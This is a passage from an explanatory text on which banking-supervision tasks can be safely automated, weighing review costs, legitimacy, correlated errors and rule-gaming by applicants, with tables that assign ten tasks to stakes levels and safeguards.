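The value of c depends on what the reviewer can see. Canale gives an example with two versions of an invented company project. The text of all 26 Word documents was identical, but a separate data file showed a difference in the checks on the supplier. One version should have gone ahead and the other needed more work. A reviewer who read only the Word documents could not have decided both cases correctly, so paying for that review would have wasted money.

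### What the formula leaves out

A person may have a legal right to human intervention or a hearing regardless of the cost, and a supervisor can't use the formula to override that right. The formula also gives every euro the same weight, although losing €500 hardly matters to a bank and may leave a family unable to pay its rent. A supervisor could adjust for this by weighting losses to individuals more heavily.

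**Legitimacy** is harder to quantify. A banker whose career is at risk may reasonably want to explain the situation to a person who can respond, even if software would reach the right answer. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems often behave like indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral attitudes too uniform. In an office of twenty officials, a few will usually go out of their way to help somebody with an unusual problem. A single program treats everyone the same, which is fairer in ordinary cases but worse for people with unusual problems.

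**Correlated errors.** An error rate of 1% might mean that one case in 100 goes wrong at random, or that a faulty register makes every decision wrong for about four days a year. The second problem is much more dangerous if the software can approve a month's applications in a morning. Reviewers who use the same register would miss the errors too. The supervisor should therefore limit how many decisions the software can issue in a day and stop it automatically if the share of approvals suddenly changes.

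Applicants may game the rules once they know them, so an error rate the supervisor measured beforehand may no longer hold. If the software approves a move to a branch that is at most 50% larger, a bank may transfer a few employees out of the new branch on paper until it is 49% larger. Bovens and Zouridis want agencies to publish their decision trees, which helps people challenge mistakes but also makes such manipulation easier. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules but keep secret which approvals officials will check.

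### Ten supervisory tasks on a grid

The grid below illustrates how these tests apply to ten tasks. It is not an official standard, and a supervisor would have to check each placement against its own law and records.

| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts settle the outcome** | Filing receipt; late-filing reminder; check for missing disclosures | Fixed late-filing fee | Public notice that a bank is below its capital minimum |
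| **Somebody has to judge** | Short extension of a deadline | Lateral reassignment; low-risk share buyback | New board member; licence withdrawal |

To place a task in the right row, the supervisor could have three officials independently decide the same 50 old files. If they almost always agree, and can point to the facts that settled each case, the task probably belongs in the upper row. A task's column depends on how much harm a mistake does and how quickly somebody can undo it.

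The next table separates favourable from adverse results because the same task often needs different treatment depending on the result. If a task has no applicant, the favourable result is that the supervisor takes no action against the bank.

| Task | Favourable result | Adverse result | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing receipt | Software confirms receipt | Software rejects an unreadable file | Immediate reason and a chance to resubmit |
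| Late-filing reminder | Software records that the report arrived | Software sends a reminder | No penalty follows from the reminder itself |
| Check for missing disclosures | Software marks the report complete | Software sends a query, and an official confirms any breach | Officials check a random sample of complete reports |
| Fixed late-filing fee | Software charges nothing | Software charges the fee if the law fixes the date and amount | An objection pauses collection, and an official considers excuses |
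| Notice of low capital | Software records that the bank meets the minimum | An official confirms the figure before publication | The bank can comment first |
| Short deadline extension | Software grants the first request each year | An official refuses | A limit on repeated requests |
| Lateral reassignment | Software approves if every check is clear | An official refuses | Temporary limits on the director's lending, and random checks |
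| Low-risk share buyback | An official approves a draft prepared by software | An official refuses | Comparison with the bank's confidential capital reports |
| New board member | An official approves, with software collecting documents | Senior decision-makers refuse | The candidate can answer doubts before the decision |
| Licence withdrawal | An official records why the bank keeps its licence after a serious warning | The supervisor's highest body withdraws it | A hearing and rapid independent review |

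The notice of low capital shows why a simple rule isn't enough to justify automation. Software can compare a ratio with a minimum more reliably than a person can. But a false notice could start a run on the bank and cost millions of euros, so an hour-long phone call to the bank is worthwhile even if only one notice in 1,000 is false.

The late-filing fee differs from Robodebt because the supervisor knows when the report arrived and doesn't have to guess anything about the bank. If the filing system was down that day, the software should not charge the fee.

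Lateral reassignment is harder to decide. The supervisor might test its six checks on 300 old transfers and find no wrongful approvals, but an error rate of 1% would still be plausible. If a wrongly approved director could cause €200,000 in bad loans and a reviewer would catch 40% of the errors, each review would prevent an average loss of €800, far more than the €60 cost of an hour of an official's time. If head office has to approve the director's larger loans for the first few months, the likely loss from a wrongful approval might fall to €10,000. A review would then prevent an average loss of only €40, so the supervisor can let the software approve transfers. Without such a limit, an official should keep approving them until the supervisor has much better evidence about the software.

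Removing the official from decisions on share buybacks would save little time, because the ECB already makes most of them within a week. A mistake could also leave a bank with too little capital.

Licence withdrawals are too serious to automate. They are also rare, and automating rare tasks can increase the total work. In an illustration by Canale, a team spends 120 hours a month on five reviews that take 24 hours each. After automation, the team needs 174 hours, because staff still spend time on difficult cases and maintaining the system takes 66 hours. For simpler reviews, with 95 cases a month, the same maintenance is spread over far more cases, and the total work falls by 64%.

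Even for frequent tasks, software may save a smaller share of staff time than the share of cases it decides. If officials keep 20% of the cases and those take twice as long as the average case, they keep 40% of the work. A supervisor that automates 80% of its transfers and then cuts 80% of the staff would have too few people left for the difficult transfers.

A task's position on the grid can also change. A transfer to a branch that lends mainly to local families has lower stakes than one to a branch that finances shipyards, and a new law might replace an open standard with a fixed list. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recommend reassessing automated jobs every quarter. For a supervisor with a few hundred transfers a year, an annual reassessment is probably enough, with another whenever the law, the software or the kind of application changes.
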